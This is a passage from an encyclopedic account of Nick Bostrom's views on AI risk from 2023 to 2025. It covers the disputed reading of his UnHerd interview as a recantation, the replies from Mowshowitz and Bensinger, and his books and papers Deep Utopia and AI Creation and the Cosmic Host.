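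He did not draw a policy position from this worry. In the edited text and the transcript of the closing part, he named no law or regulation that he opposed. He mentioned the British summit and the White House order only to show how far existential risk had moved from science fiction into government, a change he found "striking". He never called the danger from AI small. He warned about a stigma strong enough to end AI development for good, and a person could share that worry while supporting every rule governments had proposed by then.

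### "Do you regret that focus on risk?"

Near the end of the video, Read said that a scholar of existential risk is often asked to talk about terrifying futures, including on her own programme, and asked Bostrom, "Do you regret that focus on risk?" In the transcript Mowshowitz quotes, Bostrom began his answer with "Yeah, because I think, now", then broke off and started again with the history of the subject.

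Bostrom said there had been a "deficit for decades" in concern about AI. It should have been obvious that AI would eventually succeed and that people would then have to control it, yet perhaps 10,000 people were building AI while "like five or something" were thinking about how to do so. He said that had changed, and there was "less need now maybe" to add to the concern. When Read suggested that the "doomerist work is done", Bostrom agreed only in part. He said some people were still dismissing the risks and repeated that there should be more concern.

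Taken literally, "Yeah, because" means that Bostrom regretted the focus, but the reason he then gave does not support regret. If almost nobody was working on a serious danger, warning people about it was right. Now that many others are doing so, there is a reason to work on something else, but not to regret having started. Mowshowitz accepted that Bostrom had expressed regret but was puzzled by it, because the answer seemed to him to show that raising concern had been right from 2014 until at least mid-2023.

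Bostrom may not have meant "Yeah" as an answer. He begins five replies with it in the part of the interview that Mowshowitz quotes, and in one of them he then qualifies what Read has just said. He may also have started to say that he regretted something about the present, since his words just before he broke off were "I think, now".

His other remarks make it unlikely that he wished he had warned people less. He had complained to The New York Times in April about thirty wasted years. In the same UnHerd interview, he welcomed the new attention to risk and said that humanity could have been "in a much better position" if it had come sooner. His view that the subject needed something other than more alarm was not new either, as he had said much the same to Andy Fitch in about 2016.

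## How the 2023 remarks were read

Within three days of the UnHerd interview, people who wanted faster AI development were presenting it as a confession. People who feared AI replied that they disagreed with little of what Bostrom had said. Both groups were mostly arguing about the last few minutes of the video.

### The claim that Bostrom had recanted

Jordan Chase-Young wrote a short introduction to his transcript, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Bostrom Goes Unheard*. He began with "FINALLY" and announced that Bostrom, an "AI x-risker" (someone worried about existential risk from AI), "regrets focusing on AI risk" and now worries that herd mentality "will drive us to crush AI".

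The first part relies on Bostrom's ambiguous "Yeah" in reply to Read's question about regret. The second part greatly overstates his worry, since he had called overshoot unlikely. The introduction also left out his view that people should be more concerned than they were, though the transcript that followed included it.

The writer Louis Anslow went further, saying that Bostrom had "broken ranks". On 11 November he posted that Bostrom was admitting that AI panic "feels out of control right now". But Bostrom had described a future danger, and in November 2023 Bostrom thought there was still too little alarm.

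The Daily Beast's *AI Doomers Are Starting to Admit It* announced an "about-face" by one of AI's biggest doomsayers. The article embeds Anslow's post and calls the European Union's AI Act "impending", so it appeared after 11 November 2023 and before the Act became law in 2024. The headline refers to "doomers" in the plural, but Bostrom is the only one the article presents as having changed his position. It contrasts him with Eliezer Yudkowsky and the technology critic Tristan Harris, who had not softened their views.

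The body of the article is fairer than its headline. It reports that Bostrom still found public concern too low and a ban unlikely, and even complains that he thought a ban less likely than AI turning against humanity. These views are hard to reconcile with a reversal of his position. The article also attributes the panic to "alarmist rhetoric he fueled", as if he had accepted the blame, but in UnHerd's edited text he mainly credits technical progress.

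The Daily Beast's own argument doesn't depend on what Bostrom meant. It said that exaggerated fears of biotechnology had worsened malnutrition and killed millions, and that opposition to nuclear power had prolonged the use of fossil fuels. It called the danger from superintelligent AI, by contrast, "purely theoretical".

These cases are good evidence that societies can restrict a useful technology too much, but weaker evidence that they could ban one permanently, because many countries kept their nuclear plants and many farmers grow genetically modified crops. The contrast with AI is also unfair, because both dangers were theoretical in 2023. Human extinction can have no precedent, since nobody would be left to record it, and no society has permanently banned AI.

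### Cowen's joke about the Antichrist

On his blog, Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen linked to Chase-Young's post with the words "Nick Bostrom no longer the Antichrist". He was alluding to the views of Peter Thiel, co-founder of PayPal and the surveillance company Palantir. In some Christian traditions, the Antichrist is a figure who unites humanity under one rule before the end of the world. Thiel believes such a ruler would come to power by frightening people about technology and promising them "peace and safety", a phrase from one of Paul's letters.

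According to WORLD's *A remarkable word of warning*, Thiel told the Oxford Union that Bostrom wanted an aggressively policed system of global governance, and then turned to the Antichrist. Bullard's *The Real Stakes, and Real Story, of Peter Thiel's Antichrist Obsession* uses attendees' memories to reconstruct a 2023 lecture in Paris in which Thiel suggested that the Antichrist might be someone like Bostrom. Thiel was objecting to the policing and global governance that Bostrom had discussed in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*.

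Bostrom did not withdraw that paper's proposals when he spoke to Read, so Thiel had no reason to drop his objections. In February 2024 Thiel raised the paper with Cowen in Conversations with Tyler's *Political Theology* (2024) and said that its remedies sounded "at least as scary as the AI". According to Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025), he later named Bostrom among the "legionnaires of the Antichrist" who want a world government "to stop science". This is wrong about Bostrom, who had rejected a general halt to technology in the paper Thiel criticized.

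Thiel and Bostrom agree on more than Thiel acknowledges. Thiel told Cowen that any list of existential risks should include a totalitarian world government, a risk Bostrom already included. They disagree about whether stronger global governance would make the world safer overall.

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist and one of the best-known advocates of faster AI development, did not welcome Bostrom as a convert and replied only "FFS". He gave no reason, but he was probably exasperated that Bostrom was still telling people that AI was more dangerous than most of them had realised. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) quotes a manifesto from the previous month in which Andreessen listed "existential risk" among the names of a "mass demoralization campaign" against technology.

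### What people worried about extinction already thought

Mowshowitz replied to the celebrations with *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, a forum post dated 13 November (LessWrong, 2023). He divided the closing part of the interview into four claims and found only one of them unusual among people who fear that AI will kill everyone. Bostrom's earlier writings can also show whether each claim was new for him.

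| Claim in the interview | Common among people worried about extinction, according to Mowshowitz | Bostrom's earlier position |
|---|---|---|
| Never building AGI would be tragic | Yes | He had counted a permanent end to progress as an existential catastrophe since 2002 |
| Humanity might overshoot and never build it | Yes, though they differ on how likely it is | He had listed the possibility in 2002 and thought it fairly unlikely |
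| He regrets focusing on risk | No | None |
| AGI could protect against biotechnology and nanotechnology | Yes, almost universally | He had argued this since 2002 |

Rob Bensinger, who worked at Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), supplied the best evidence for the first row. He reposted his statement of 25 June 2022 that MIRI's leaders thought never building AGI "would be the worst catastrophe in history" and would mean losing nearly all of the future's value. He had written this more than a year before the interview, so he was not adjusting MIRI's position to make Bostrom's remarks look ordinary. If MIRI, among the most pessimistic organisations in the field, already held this view, Bostrom was not disagreeing with the field's pessimists by expressing it.

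The agreement in the last row is limited, because a person can accept that AGI would help against engineered diseases and still want to wait for it. Mowshowitz expected that it would be decades before he worried more about synthetic biology or nanotechnology than about nuclear war, unless AI made those technologies more dangerous. He thought that AI short of AGI was already doing so.

Two commenters on his post also resisted Bostrom's argument. One argued that settlements in space could protect humanity from most of the other dangers, so only the protection AI adds beyond that should count in its favor. Another wanted almost every other technological revolution to come first, as practice for AI.

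### How much alarm is enough

Bensinger shared Bostrom's horror of a world without AGI but thought Bostrom was "quite wrong" about the balance of dangers. He wrote that underreaction was "hugely more likely, and hugely more costly". The second claim seems to conflict with his own statement about MIRI. If never building AGI would mean losing nearly everything, it is hard to see how overreacting could be so much less harmful than underreacting.

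Most overreactions would not last forever, whereas Bostrom feared one that nobody could correct. Bensinger distinguished two catastrophes, rushing into superintelligence and never building it, from the lesser misfortune of a society that takes far too long to build it. He expected some excessive delay even in futures that go well, because real societies make mistakes. One of Mowshowitz's readers argued similarly that people would have a thousand years to correct too much caution but no time to correct a misaligned AI that had killed them.

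Bostrom and Bensinger needed to settle how much more public concern about AI would do good. Suppose, using invented figures, that a public campaign about the dangers of AI would cut the chance of extinction from 30 to 25 per cent and raise the chance of a permanent ban from 1 to 3 per cent. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the campaign is worthwhile, because the combined risk falls from 31 to 28 per cent. A second campaign that cut extinction risk by only one more percentage point and raised the risk of a ban by three would do harm. Bostrom wanted concern to reach the best level and stop there, which in this example means running only the first campaign. Bensinger could accept the same reasoning and still believe that many useful campaigns remained.

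Mowshowitz traced the disagreement between Bostrom and Bensinger mainly to how hard it would be to stop AI development. If governments can easily restrict computer hardware, a modest rise in public concern may produce adequate precautions and a large one may produce a ban, but if AI development is very hard to restrain, even great alarm may achieve too little. Mowshowitz also noted that Bensinger thought AI built soon would very probably be fatal, and that Bostrom took more seriously the idea that a society could lock itself permanently into its current opinions.

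Mowshowitz called never building AGI "far less tragic than everyone dying" and said he would choose it over the risks he then expected. People who agree about every probability could still disagree about how much to frighten the public if they weigh these two outcomes differently.

His post also exposed an inconsistency among some advocates of faster AI development. They argue that trying to slow AI is futile because nobody can stop it, but also that people could stop it so easily that even discussing the risks is reckless. Cowen, among others, had argued that it was impossible to prevent AGI for very long. If that is right, Bostrom's new worry was largely unfounded, and it is strange to celebrate it.

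### Whether concern is a single dial

Bostrom spoke of an "optimal level of concern", as if society could only have more or less of it. Rob Miles, who makes educational videos about AI safety, wrote that there was no "single big dial labelled 'reaction'". He expected society to underreact and overreact at the same time, by taking drastic steps that help little and neglecting simple ones that would help much more.

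For example, a government might forbid doctors to use a harmless diagnostic program while letting companies train ever more powerful models without inspection. More public concern could make both mistakes worse. Mowshowitz thought regulation often went wrong in roughly this way, and he accused some accelerationists of lobbying for that result when they tried to keep the most advanced systems free of rules.

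More generally, he said that the better a society is at choosing its responses, the less concern it needs, because it wastes less effort on measures that don't work. A society that can only react crudely needs more alarm for the same protection, and the alarm does more damage. On this account, no single level of concern is best for every society, and teaching officials which precautions matter may be worth more than making the public either calmer or more afraid.

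Bostrom's own remarks pointed the same way. He told Read that "Is technology X good or bad?" is too simple a question, and that people should ask which technologies to speed up and which to slow down. He didn't apply this approach to public attitudes, where he feared that people move in herds. Both positions are reasonable, since experts may be able to make distinctions that a frightened crowd will ignore.

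Bensinger conceded much of this. He called the attempt to mobilise politicians and the public "a bit of a last-resort desperation move", with consequences that would be hard to predict or steer. Mowshowitz hoped for a more discriminating debate, but thought people would have to raise the alarm even if it proved as blunt as a wrecking ball. A reader of his post disagreed, arguing that publicity would make AI risk a partisan issue, so it was better to seek quiet agreements between the parties. That argument supports Bostrom's worry about stampedes more directly than anything said by the people celebrating his supposed recantation.

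### Accurate words, misleading summary

Mowshowitz called the introduction "highly misleading" but did not accuse Chase-Young of lying. He thanked him for supplying the long transcript, which let readers check the introduction. Because Bostrom's first word had been "Yeah", Mowshowitz thought the post stayed within the rules of "bounded distrust", the idea that a source may slant its account heavily while avoiding outright falsehoods.

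Bensinger described Bostrom as worrying about a "strong chance" of overreaction, but Bostrom had said that overreaction was unlikely. Bensinger was therefore partly arguing against a claim nobody had made. Mowshowitz suspected that the way people were presenting the interview had caused the mistake.

The title of UnHerd's video (2023) presented the interview as a warning that AI would lead to tyranny, which Bostrom had discussed only as a possibility. The Browser, which recommends articles and had no obvious stake in the dispute, highlighted his argument for getting AI before a biotechnology revolution. That argument was one of the oldest ideas in the interview.

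Misleading summaries also discourage the candour that Bensinger valued. He was "extremely glad" that people worried about extinction would openly discuss overreaction, because it allowed them to change strategy if they were wrong. If opponents treat every mention of overreaction as conceding the argument, fewer people will bring it up, and public debate will contain more of the one-sided alarm that Bostrom feared.

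Bostrom's words support the reading that he still held his earlier beliefs and had added a warning. He didn't recant, since he said neither that AI was less dangerous than he used to think nor that he had been wrong to raise the alarm. Mowshowitz suggested that Bostrom regretted writing only about risk and never mentioning overshoot, but Bostrom had written about halted progress for two decades, and the explanation he gave Read was about how long people had neglected the danger.

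People who read the remarks as a recantation were right that something had changed. Mowshowitz himself noticed "a substantial shift in emphasis" from an older question-and-answer session, in which Bostrom had said that humanity should build AI "not any time soon". By November 2023, Bostrom was warning in a public interview that fear could also destroy the future.

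## Deep Utopia and the turn to a world without scarcity (2024)

On 27 March 2024, less than five months after his interview with Read, Bostrom published *Deep Utopia*, a book about life after AI has solved every practical problem. He introduced it by asking what a greyhound would do with the mechanical lure if it ever caught it. Bostrom (2024) supposes that people develop superintelligence "safely and ethically" and use it well, so that nobody needs human labour any more. He calls this future a solved world and asks what people would do there and whether their lives would have meaning.

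*Deep Utopia* assumes that the development of AI goes well, without arguing that this is likely. Bostrom told Clearer Thinking that the book "just brackets" the problems of alignment, governance and the treatment of digital minds so that he could ask what comes afterwards. He thought somebody should ask this, but that most of humanity's effort should go into getting there without destroying itself. The book is therefore consistent even with a belief that AI has a 90 per cent chance of killing everyone.

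The book is written as a week of lectures by an older, slightly ridiculous Bostrom, with fables about a fox and a space heater in between. A dean stops the last lecture before the speaker can reveal the meaning of life. In a review also titled *Deep Utopia*, the philosopher Matthew Hammerton (2024) warns that Bostrom tries out ideas and hedges on several key questions without defending one central thesis. The ideas still build on one another in a fairly clear order.

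### From full refrigerators to a solved world

Medieval peasants dreamed of the Land of Cockaigne, where the walls were made of sausages and the sky rained cheese. In *AI and the meaning of life*, an interview for The Independent, Cuthbertson observes that, by a peasant's standards, anyone with a full refrigerator and a food-delivery app already lives there.

People have grown richer without giving up work. About a century ago the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that people would become four to eight times richer and scarcely need to work. Bostrom told Clearer Thinking that people now work perhaps 25 per cent less and have used most of the gain to consume more. Much of that extra consumption is spent competing with the neighbours. For example, if two billionaires each want the longest yacht in the world, no amount of economic growth can satisfy both.

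People in a solved world might still want longer yachts, but they could not get them by working, because nobody would pay for human labour if AI did everything better and more cheaply. Bostrom allows for some exceptions. Chace, who also reviewed the book, mentions jobs in which customers want a conscious worker, but conscious machines could take those as well.

The next step is a "post-instrumental" world, in which human effort has almost no practical use even outside paid work. The step after that is a "plastic" world, in which people can change anything at will, including their own bodies and minds. Both depend on technological maturity. Bostrom told Clearer Thinking that such a world might arrive not long after superintelligence, if things went well.

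Learning Italian, an example that is not from the book, shows how each step removes a reason for effort.

| Stage | What has changed | Why learn Italian? |
|---|---|---|
| Abundance | Goods are plentiful, but people still have jobs | An employer in Milan may require it |
| No work | AI does paid work better and more cheaply | To read Dante or talk to Italian friends |
| No practical use for effort | AI can get almost any result without human help | Studying is the slow way, since AI can install the language |
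| Minds and bodies changeable at will | People can redesign their own abilities and feelings | You could give yourself a passion for irregular verbs |

Someone who wants to speak Italian today has to study for years. At technological maturity, an AI could edit the connections in her brain overnight, and she would wake up with the vocabulary, the grammar and a good accent. Hammerton reports that Bostrom devotes a five-page handout to whether such editing is feasible. She could still choose to study, but studying would give her no better command of the language than the editing would.

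### Shallow and deep redundancy

Bostrom calls the loss of jobs "shallow redundancy" and considers it the easier problem. People without jobs could still raise children, play music or learn Italian for pleasure. They would need a culture that valued "enjoyment and appreciation rather than usefulness and efficiency", and schools that taught children to live well without a career. He points out that some researchers think Stone Age people worked as little as four hours a day.

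Keynes was less hopeful. The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work* quotes his verdict that the behaviour of the rich in his own day made the outlook "very depressing". But he also blamed the way people had been "trained too long to strive and not to enjoy", and Bostrom wants to change that training. The idle rich of the 1930s are therefore poor evidence of how people would behave after a different education.

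In deep redundancy, hobbies and private projects lose their practical point too. Tiny robots could condition your muscles while you slept, so you would not need to exercise. In a passage Cuthbertson quotes, Bostrom suggests that parents would even be "slightly harming" their child whenever they provided the care themselves, because an AI could be a perfect substitute.

That conclusion holds only if the value of care to a child does not depend on who provides it. A machine might be more patient at bedtime, but it could not give a child the experience of being raised by her own mother. If that experience is part of what is good for the child, the machine is not a perfect substitute. Bostrom's account of purposes that come from other people, described below, leaves room for this answer. Chace sees another problem with relying on parenthood for life's purpose, since it would fill only a small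 part of a very long life.

Bostrom compares practical needs to an insect's exoskeleton. People have to earn the rent and brush their teeth, and these demands structure their days. Without them, he told Clearer Thinking, people might become "contented pleasure blobs".

People who could redesign their minds would not have to feel bored, but their lives might still be boring. Chace cites Bostrom's example from Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, in which a character called Peer has rewired his brain to delight in carving chair legs and is still delighted after carving hundreds of thousands. Most readers would not want Peer's life, even though he is perfectly happy.

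Interesting discoveries might also run out. In a passage quoted by steve.blog (2024), Bostrom predicts that "objective interestingness" will probably peak around the arrival of superintelligence and might stay very high for about a decade before it declines. The reviewer considers this "patently false", because every new idea can combine with all the earlier ones, so the supply never ends. But important ideas could still run out. Even if they didn't, machines would find them faster than people, so human researchers would still be redundant.

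### What would be left to do

Bostrom offers five kinds of value that could survive, which he calls "five rings of defence". The first is pleasure. He told Clearer Thinking that pleasure is intellectually uninteresting but might be "the most important single thing", and that people who sneer at it might change their minds if they tried what mature technology could offer. He also thought that ending present suffering might be reason enough to want utopia.

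The second is rich experience. People could enjoy understanding a deep truth or contemplating something beautiful, perhaps with minds able to appreciate much more than ours. The woman who woke up speaking Italian, for example, could read Dante with a finer sense of the poetry than any living scholar has.

The third is activity that people value for its own sake. Unlike great discoveries, small pleasures of this kind are renewable. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, quotes Bostrom's point that Shakespeare might have nothing new to offer after decades of study, but a cup of tea on your 200th birthday may be as good as one you drank a century earlier.

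The fourth is artificial purpose. Golfers could carry the ball to each of the eighteen holes, but they have adopted a goal that includes using a club. Similarly, someone could decide to learn Italian by study alone. Brain editing would not help her, because studying is part of the goal.

The fifth is purpose that comes from other people and traditions. Suppose a grandmother wants her granddaughter to learn the family's language as she did, by studying a grammar book and making many mistakes. The granddaughter cares about this wish, and no machine can fulfil it for her. Many traditions are similar, in that a family that sent robots to perform its rituals would not be keeping them up.

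Bostrom also thinks people would discover reasons they now overlook. He told Clearer Thinking that "quiet values", such as honouring ancestors or giving one's life a beautiful shape, are like stars in daylight, present but rarely noticed because pain and injustice are so much brighter. This is a hopeful conjecture, and he offers little evidence that the quiet values would be enough. But it explains why a life built around them can look trivial now, while so much urgent work remains.

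### Whether invented purposes are hollow

A golfer does not need the ball to be in the hole. If all human projects became like golf, people might feel that they were only pretending to have something to do. Bostrom raised this objection himself on Clearer Thinking, calling such goals "fake purposes in some sense". He replied that other people's wishes can supply real ones. The granddaughter has a real purpose because somebody she loves wants something that only she can give.

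Alexander finds this reply "a little gimmicky". In his version, one person promises to be sad unless a second person climbs Everest, which gives the second a real reason to climb it. The first person agrees to this to give the second a purpose, so they have created a need in order for somebody to meet it. Bostrom admitted that the two-person case was "a bit hokey" but said that subtler versions are common. Alexander thinks it more natural to compete in a sport that one's community cares about, or to carry out a dead grandmother's last request.

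Bostrom's reply faces a further difficulty in a plastic world, where the living grandmother could edit her own mind so that she no longer cared how the girl learned Italian. Both could then be happy without any study, but this would remove her wish without granting it. Most parents would refuse a pill that stopped them caring what became of their children, however content it made them. The reply therefore works well for wishes that people would refuse to give up, but less well for those they adopt only to keep their friends busy.

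Artificial purposes may also need more uncertainty than a solved world contains. Alexander imagines that scientists understand genes and training so fully that a computer can tell each weightlifter exactly how much they will lift in two years, which would make a contest between them dull. The athletes could agree not to consult the computer, but they would also have to agree on what bodies to compete in, since anyone could have a stronger one. Alexander prefers zones where utopia is suspended and a climber who falls into a crevasse really dies, an idea Bostrom mentions only in passing.

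Bostrom also responds to people who think a meaningful life must make the world better. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz holds that meaning requires orienting oneself towards the good in a way that produces value, and Bostrom accepts that people whose efforts are redundant would fail this test. Hammerton explains that Bostrom then asks why it isn't enough to love and appreciate the good, which people could do better in utopia than now. In Bostrom's own theory, meaning comes from a purpose that takes up much of a person's life and reaches beyond its everyday concerns, so a life can be meaningful without producing anything useful.

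This shows that at least one reasonable theory allows meaningful lives in a solved world. Hammerton objects that Bostrom doesn't defend the theory systematically against its rivals or explain how to weigh lost meaning against added pleasure. A person who cares mainly about being needed could accept the argument and still prefer the present. The argument therefore only partly answers the objection about hollow purposes, but that objection concerns one part of life in utopia, and the same person would have to weigh it against the end of disease and unwanted death.

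### Who would get there, and when

Several reviewers were more troubled by Bostrom's assumptions. In *Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, published on Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson thinks it "quite unlikely" that creatures like us would long remain rich, at peace and in full control of a world containing far more capable beings. He also finds the book's values parochial, because people from other cultures might care more about honour or having countless descendants and find little in it about fulfilling those desires.

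A philosopher can reasonably assume peace and human control to study what is valuable, much as a physicist can ignore friction. Hanson's objection becomes more serious if readers take the book as a forecast of what AI will probably bring, because they would then overlook the hardest part of the problem. Bostrom agrees that this part is hard, since he listed alignment and governance among the obstacles still to be overcome.

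In *Nick Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, Smith complains that Bostrom forgets that however equal people are in utopia, "some will be more equal than others". Alexander notes that Bostrom barely touches on politics. Both are good objections. AI could produce enough for everybody while a few owners or one government controlled it, and people whose labour nobody needed could not gain a share by going on strike. Bostrom rules this out by supposing that humanity governs superintelligence well. The omission affects any estimate of what ordinary people would gain from AI. If superintelligence worked perfectly but only half of humanity had access to its benefits, a randomly chosen person would have only an even chance of receiving them.

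The reviewer at steve.blog thinks Bostrom says too little in *Deep Utopia* about how people should live when AI has taken their jobs but they still have ordinary bodies and minds. He argues that people will have to live through this period because AI will be able to do most jobs long before anyone can edit a brain or live almost forever. In his view, reverse-engineering the brain is harder than building AGI, and trials of treatments for ageing could take a century.

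Some deep redundancy could arrive without brain editing. An earpiece that translated every conversation would remove most of the practical need to learn Italian, and an AI tutor or nanny would need no new biology either. Some of Bostrom's questions could therefore arise early, but his most striking answers, the greatly expanded pleasures and experiences, would have to wait for new biology.

The length of that wait also affects who would benefit. Bostrom thinks a solved world could follow soon after superintelligence, presumably because superintelligent researchers would work much faster than human ones. If he is right, many people now alive could enjoy it, but if safe treatments need a century of trials, most of them will die first and would gain much less from AI being built early. His person-affecting case for speed in *Astronomical Waste* had rested on the gain to people already alive.

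*Deep Utopia* contains a simple version of the same gamble. According to Arena Magazine's *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive*, Bostrom asks readers what odds they would accept on a coin that gives them a perfect life if it lands heads and kills them if it lands tails. Someone who cared only about their own expected value should accept any chance of heads above 10 per cent if they considered the perfect life ten times as good as the rest of their present one, but would need better than 50 per cent if they thought it only twice as good. The acceptable odds therefore depend largely on how good utopia would be, and the book gives no figure for that.

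The Arena reviewer, Ginevra Davis, also says that Bostrom never explores how anything other than humans could fare at technological maturity, even though any humans who reached it would probably become something else. This is a little unfair, because one of the book's fables follows a space heater that gradually becomes superintelligent after its owner leaves it a fortune, and Cuthbertson reports that Bostrom's utopia is meant for all conscious beings, including AIs. Still, most of the argument concerns creatures much like Bostrom's readers, who are the ones likely to miss being useful.

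### Why Bostrom changed the subject

Some reviewers thought Bostrom wrote the book to calm people down. In *Book review* (2024), Bayesian Investor supposes that he wanted to reduce the risk of a "Butlerian Jihad", the war against thinking machines in Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels. Chace says Bostrom's "avowed reason" was to offer relief from the "doom and gloom". But Chace is frustrated that the book contains so little about how good the future could be, when Bostrom had described its joys vividly in a 2008 essay written as if from a future utopia.

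The dates make this explanation doubtful. Bostrom had worked on the book for six years, according to Kirkus Reviews' *Bostrom Takes a Playful Dive into Utopia*, so he began around 2018, years before the public alarm of 2023 and his own worry about overshoot. He may have come to see the book as a corrective later. But a writer who wanted to win people over to AI would hardly have told them that raising their own children might harm the children, and Bostrom told Clearer Thinking that he "isn't trying to sell utopia".

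He gave Kirkus Reviews a simpler reason, saying that discussion of the future had been "stuck at a very superficial level". He said people talked about retraining workers, or concluded that AI was bad or technology good, and stopped there. He also saw a practical use for the book. He told Clearer Thinking that if a laboratory, a government or humanity as a whole ever had to decide what future it wanted, the people deciding should have something to read first. He hoped the book would put them in a generous and playful frame of mind.

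Will Knight asked him about the change in a 2024 interview for WIRED. Bostrom replied that the dangers of AI were receiving far more attention than they had ten years earlier. The leading companies now had alignment research groups, and political leaders had begun to take notice. He saw no comparable progress in thinking about where humanity would end up if it avoided disaster. This explanation resembles the answer he gave Read about the long neglect of AI risk, and it would hold even if the risk had not fallen. He later denied that the book reflected a lower estimate of the risk.

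Bostrom's other interviews that year support him. When Cuthbertson asked whether the world was heading for utopia or dystopia, he answered, "We're moving towards both, rapidly", and said that things could still go "catastrophically wrong". He told Clearer Thinking that *Superintelligence* had "held up really well" and that he had not changed his mind, though he was surprised by how humanlike current AI systems were. He also thought that weaker AI might help somebody design a biological weapon that could destroy the world before superintelligence arrived.

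Interviewers still wanted to know whether Bostrom had changed sides. In *Life in an AI Utopia*, a podcast episode recorded that July, Wright (2024) asked within three minutes whether Bostrom had "flipped on AI doom". EconTalk's *Purpose, Pleasure, and Meaning in a World Without Work* introduced him as "downright bullish" about people's ability to thrive without work. That optimism is about what happens if AI succeeds, but it is easy to mistake for confidence that AI will succeed, especially since Bostrom is famous for predicting the opposite.

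Bostrom was less sure about policy. *AGI could end humanity in more subtle ways*, The Decoder's report on the WIRED interview, quotes him as feeling "very in the dark" about AI risk after decades of research, because it is so hard to tell what makes things better or worse.

Bostrom told Knight that whoever leads the development of the most advanced AI should be able to pause at key stages, because this would help with safety. He was much more sceptical of proposals that risked turning into a permanent ban. He still thought a ban less likely than not, but more likely than it would have seemed two years earlier.

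One widely available copy of the interview quotes Bostrom as adding that it "wouldn't" be an immense tragedy if AI were never developed. This must be a mistake for "would", because he had just explained why he feared a permanent ban, and a few months earlier he had told Read that never developing advanced AI would be "tragic".

Bostrom's support for the ability to pause may commit him to more regulation than it first appears. A company nine months ahead of its rivals could stop for six months of testing and still be in front, but a company two weeks ahead would lose its lead unless its rivals stopped too, and they might do so only if a government or an agreement required it. Bostrom didn't set out these conditions in his answer to Knight, but he told Clearer Thinking that regulation and oversight might be needed to make sure researchers solved alignment in time and developers used the solution.

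## A duty to build superintelligence, and a plan for governing it (2024–2025)

In a second 2024 work, Bostrom suggested that humanity might have a moral reason to build superintelligence because other beings could want it to. In 2025 he proposed a way for companies and governments to develop AGI. Together, the papers show how he could fear a permanent ban and still give governments wide powers over AI.

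### The cosmic host

Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, argues that humanity probably lives among far more powerful beings. He calls them the "cosmic host", the being or group of beings whose preferences dominate at the largest scale. They might be civilisations that span galaxies, the operators of a computer simulation we live in, superintelligences or gods. He thinks a host probably exists because one could exist in so many ways. An infinite universe, for instance, would almost certainly contain infinitely many advanced civilisations, even if none was close enough to reach us.

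These beings might share norms, much as countries share the Geneva Conventions. Civilisations that met could negotiate, and those too far apart to exchange a signal might still cooperate by predicting each other's behaviour. For example, each would have a reason to treat strangers well if it could work out that the other would do so only if it did the same. Advanced civilisations might also come to hold similar values as they matured. Bostrom allows that none of this may happen and that the host's members may be in conflict.

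He argues that humanity would have reason to respect such norms if they exist. A passenger in a sleeping compartment, for example, has a moral reason to leave the window open if everyone else wants it open, even if he is strong enough to shut it. Humanity would also have a selfish reason, since powerful beings might treat us according to how we behave. They might also understand morality better than we do.

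### Why the host might want humanity to build it

At present these norms would have little effect on Earth, because people don't know what they are and could do little to act on them beyond one planet. A superintelligence could work out what the host wanted and act on it across a much larger region. Bostrom reasons that the host may therefore want humanity to create one, provided it expects our part of the cosmos to be better with superintelligence than without.

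A superintelligence that cared about the host's wishes would probably meet this condition. If it concluded the host would prefer it not to exist, it could shut itself down, which would limit the harm it could do. A quarrelsome superintelligence would offer no such protection, so the host might prefer that humanity build no superintelligence rather than a quarrelsome one.

This gives Bostrom a new objection to a permanent ban. In his early papers, he described permanent stagnation as a loss to humanity. If the cosmic argument is right, humanity would also be failing others with a legitimate interest in what it builds.

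But Bostrom claims only that humanity may have a moral and prudential reason to build superintelligence, which is weaker than a duty, and his analogy supports even that claim poorly. He compares humanity to parents, who have reason to raise their children to be good citizens, but a couple hardly wrong their neighbours by staying childless. The analogy better supports his advice about what kind of superintelligence to build than the idea that humanity ought to build one at all.

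### Quality or speed

One might naturally infer that a cosmic host would want humanity to take its time. A century is very short on an astronomical scale, and a careless project might produce a dangerous neighbour, so the host should care much more about the quality of the superintelligence than about when it arrives.

Bostrom accepts much of this. He tentatively ranks the mere passage of time as unimportant to the host, even if the host cares about people on Earth. About 60 million people die each year, but he estimates that everyone now alive is only about 5 per cent of the humans who have ever lived. On those figures, a year's deaths are roughly one in 2,700 of all the people so far. The same deaths are the main harm from delay in his 2026 paper, which takes the person-affecting view and leaves out cosmic considerations.

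He replies that speed still matters because most delays make it more likely that humanity will never build superintelligence. He thinks the current yearly risk of extinction is "quite low", but that the yearly risk of permanent stagnation "may not be that low". In 2002 he had thought a permanent halt much less likely than sudden extinction. The two estimates aren't strictly comparable, since the earlier one included extinction caused by superintelligence itself, but he clearly sees stagnation as a more pressing danger than he did then.

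Bostrom also warns that the decisive event may already be under way, unrecognised because its effects come much later, as a supertanker keeps moving long after its engine fails. This is a fair point, but it makes his estimate very hard to check, because a world drifting towards permanent stagnation could look the same as one that is not.

Bostrom thinks some delays are more dangerous than others, and compares two six-month pauses. In one, a company about a year ahead of its closest competitor stops voluntarily to check its safety mechanisms. In the other, campaigners persuade world leaders to forbid anyone from running advanced AI models. The company's pause tends to end by itself, because its rivals catch up. During the worldwide moratorium, opinion might harden against AI, and the agencies enforcing it might gain power and a reason to extend it.

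Some invented figures show how far this reply applies. Suppose that a superintelligence built now has a 60 per cent chance of becoming a good cosmic citizen, that a century of research would raise this to 90 per cent, and that a bad superintelligence is no worse for the host than none. The host should then prefer to wait unless waiting brings more than a one-in-three chance that humanity never builds superintelligence. If a bad superintelligence did as much harm as a good one did good, that threshold would rise to 75 per cent. By contrast, if a six-month pause for testing raised the chance of a good result only from 60 to 62 per cent, and a bad superintelligence were again no worse than none, a risk of about 3 per cent that the pause became permanent would cancel the gain.

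Bostrom is unsure whether waiting would improve the outcome. Researchers are more likely to solve alignment if they have more time. But if developers build superintelligence sooner, there may be less spare computing power for it to use, so its abilities might grow less suddenly and it might be easier to control.

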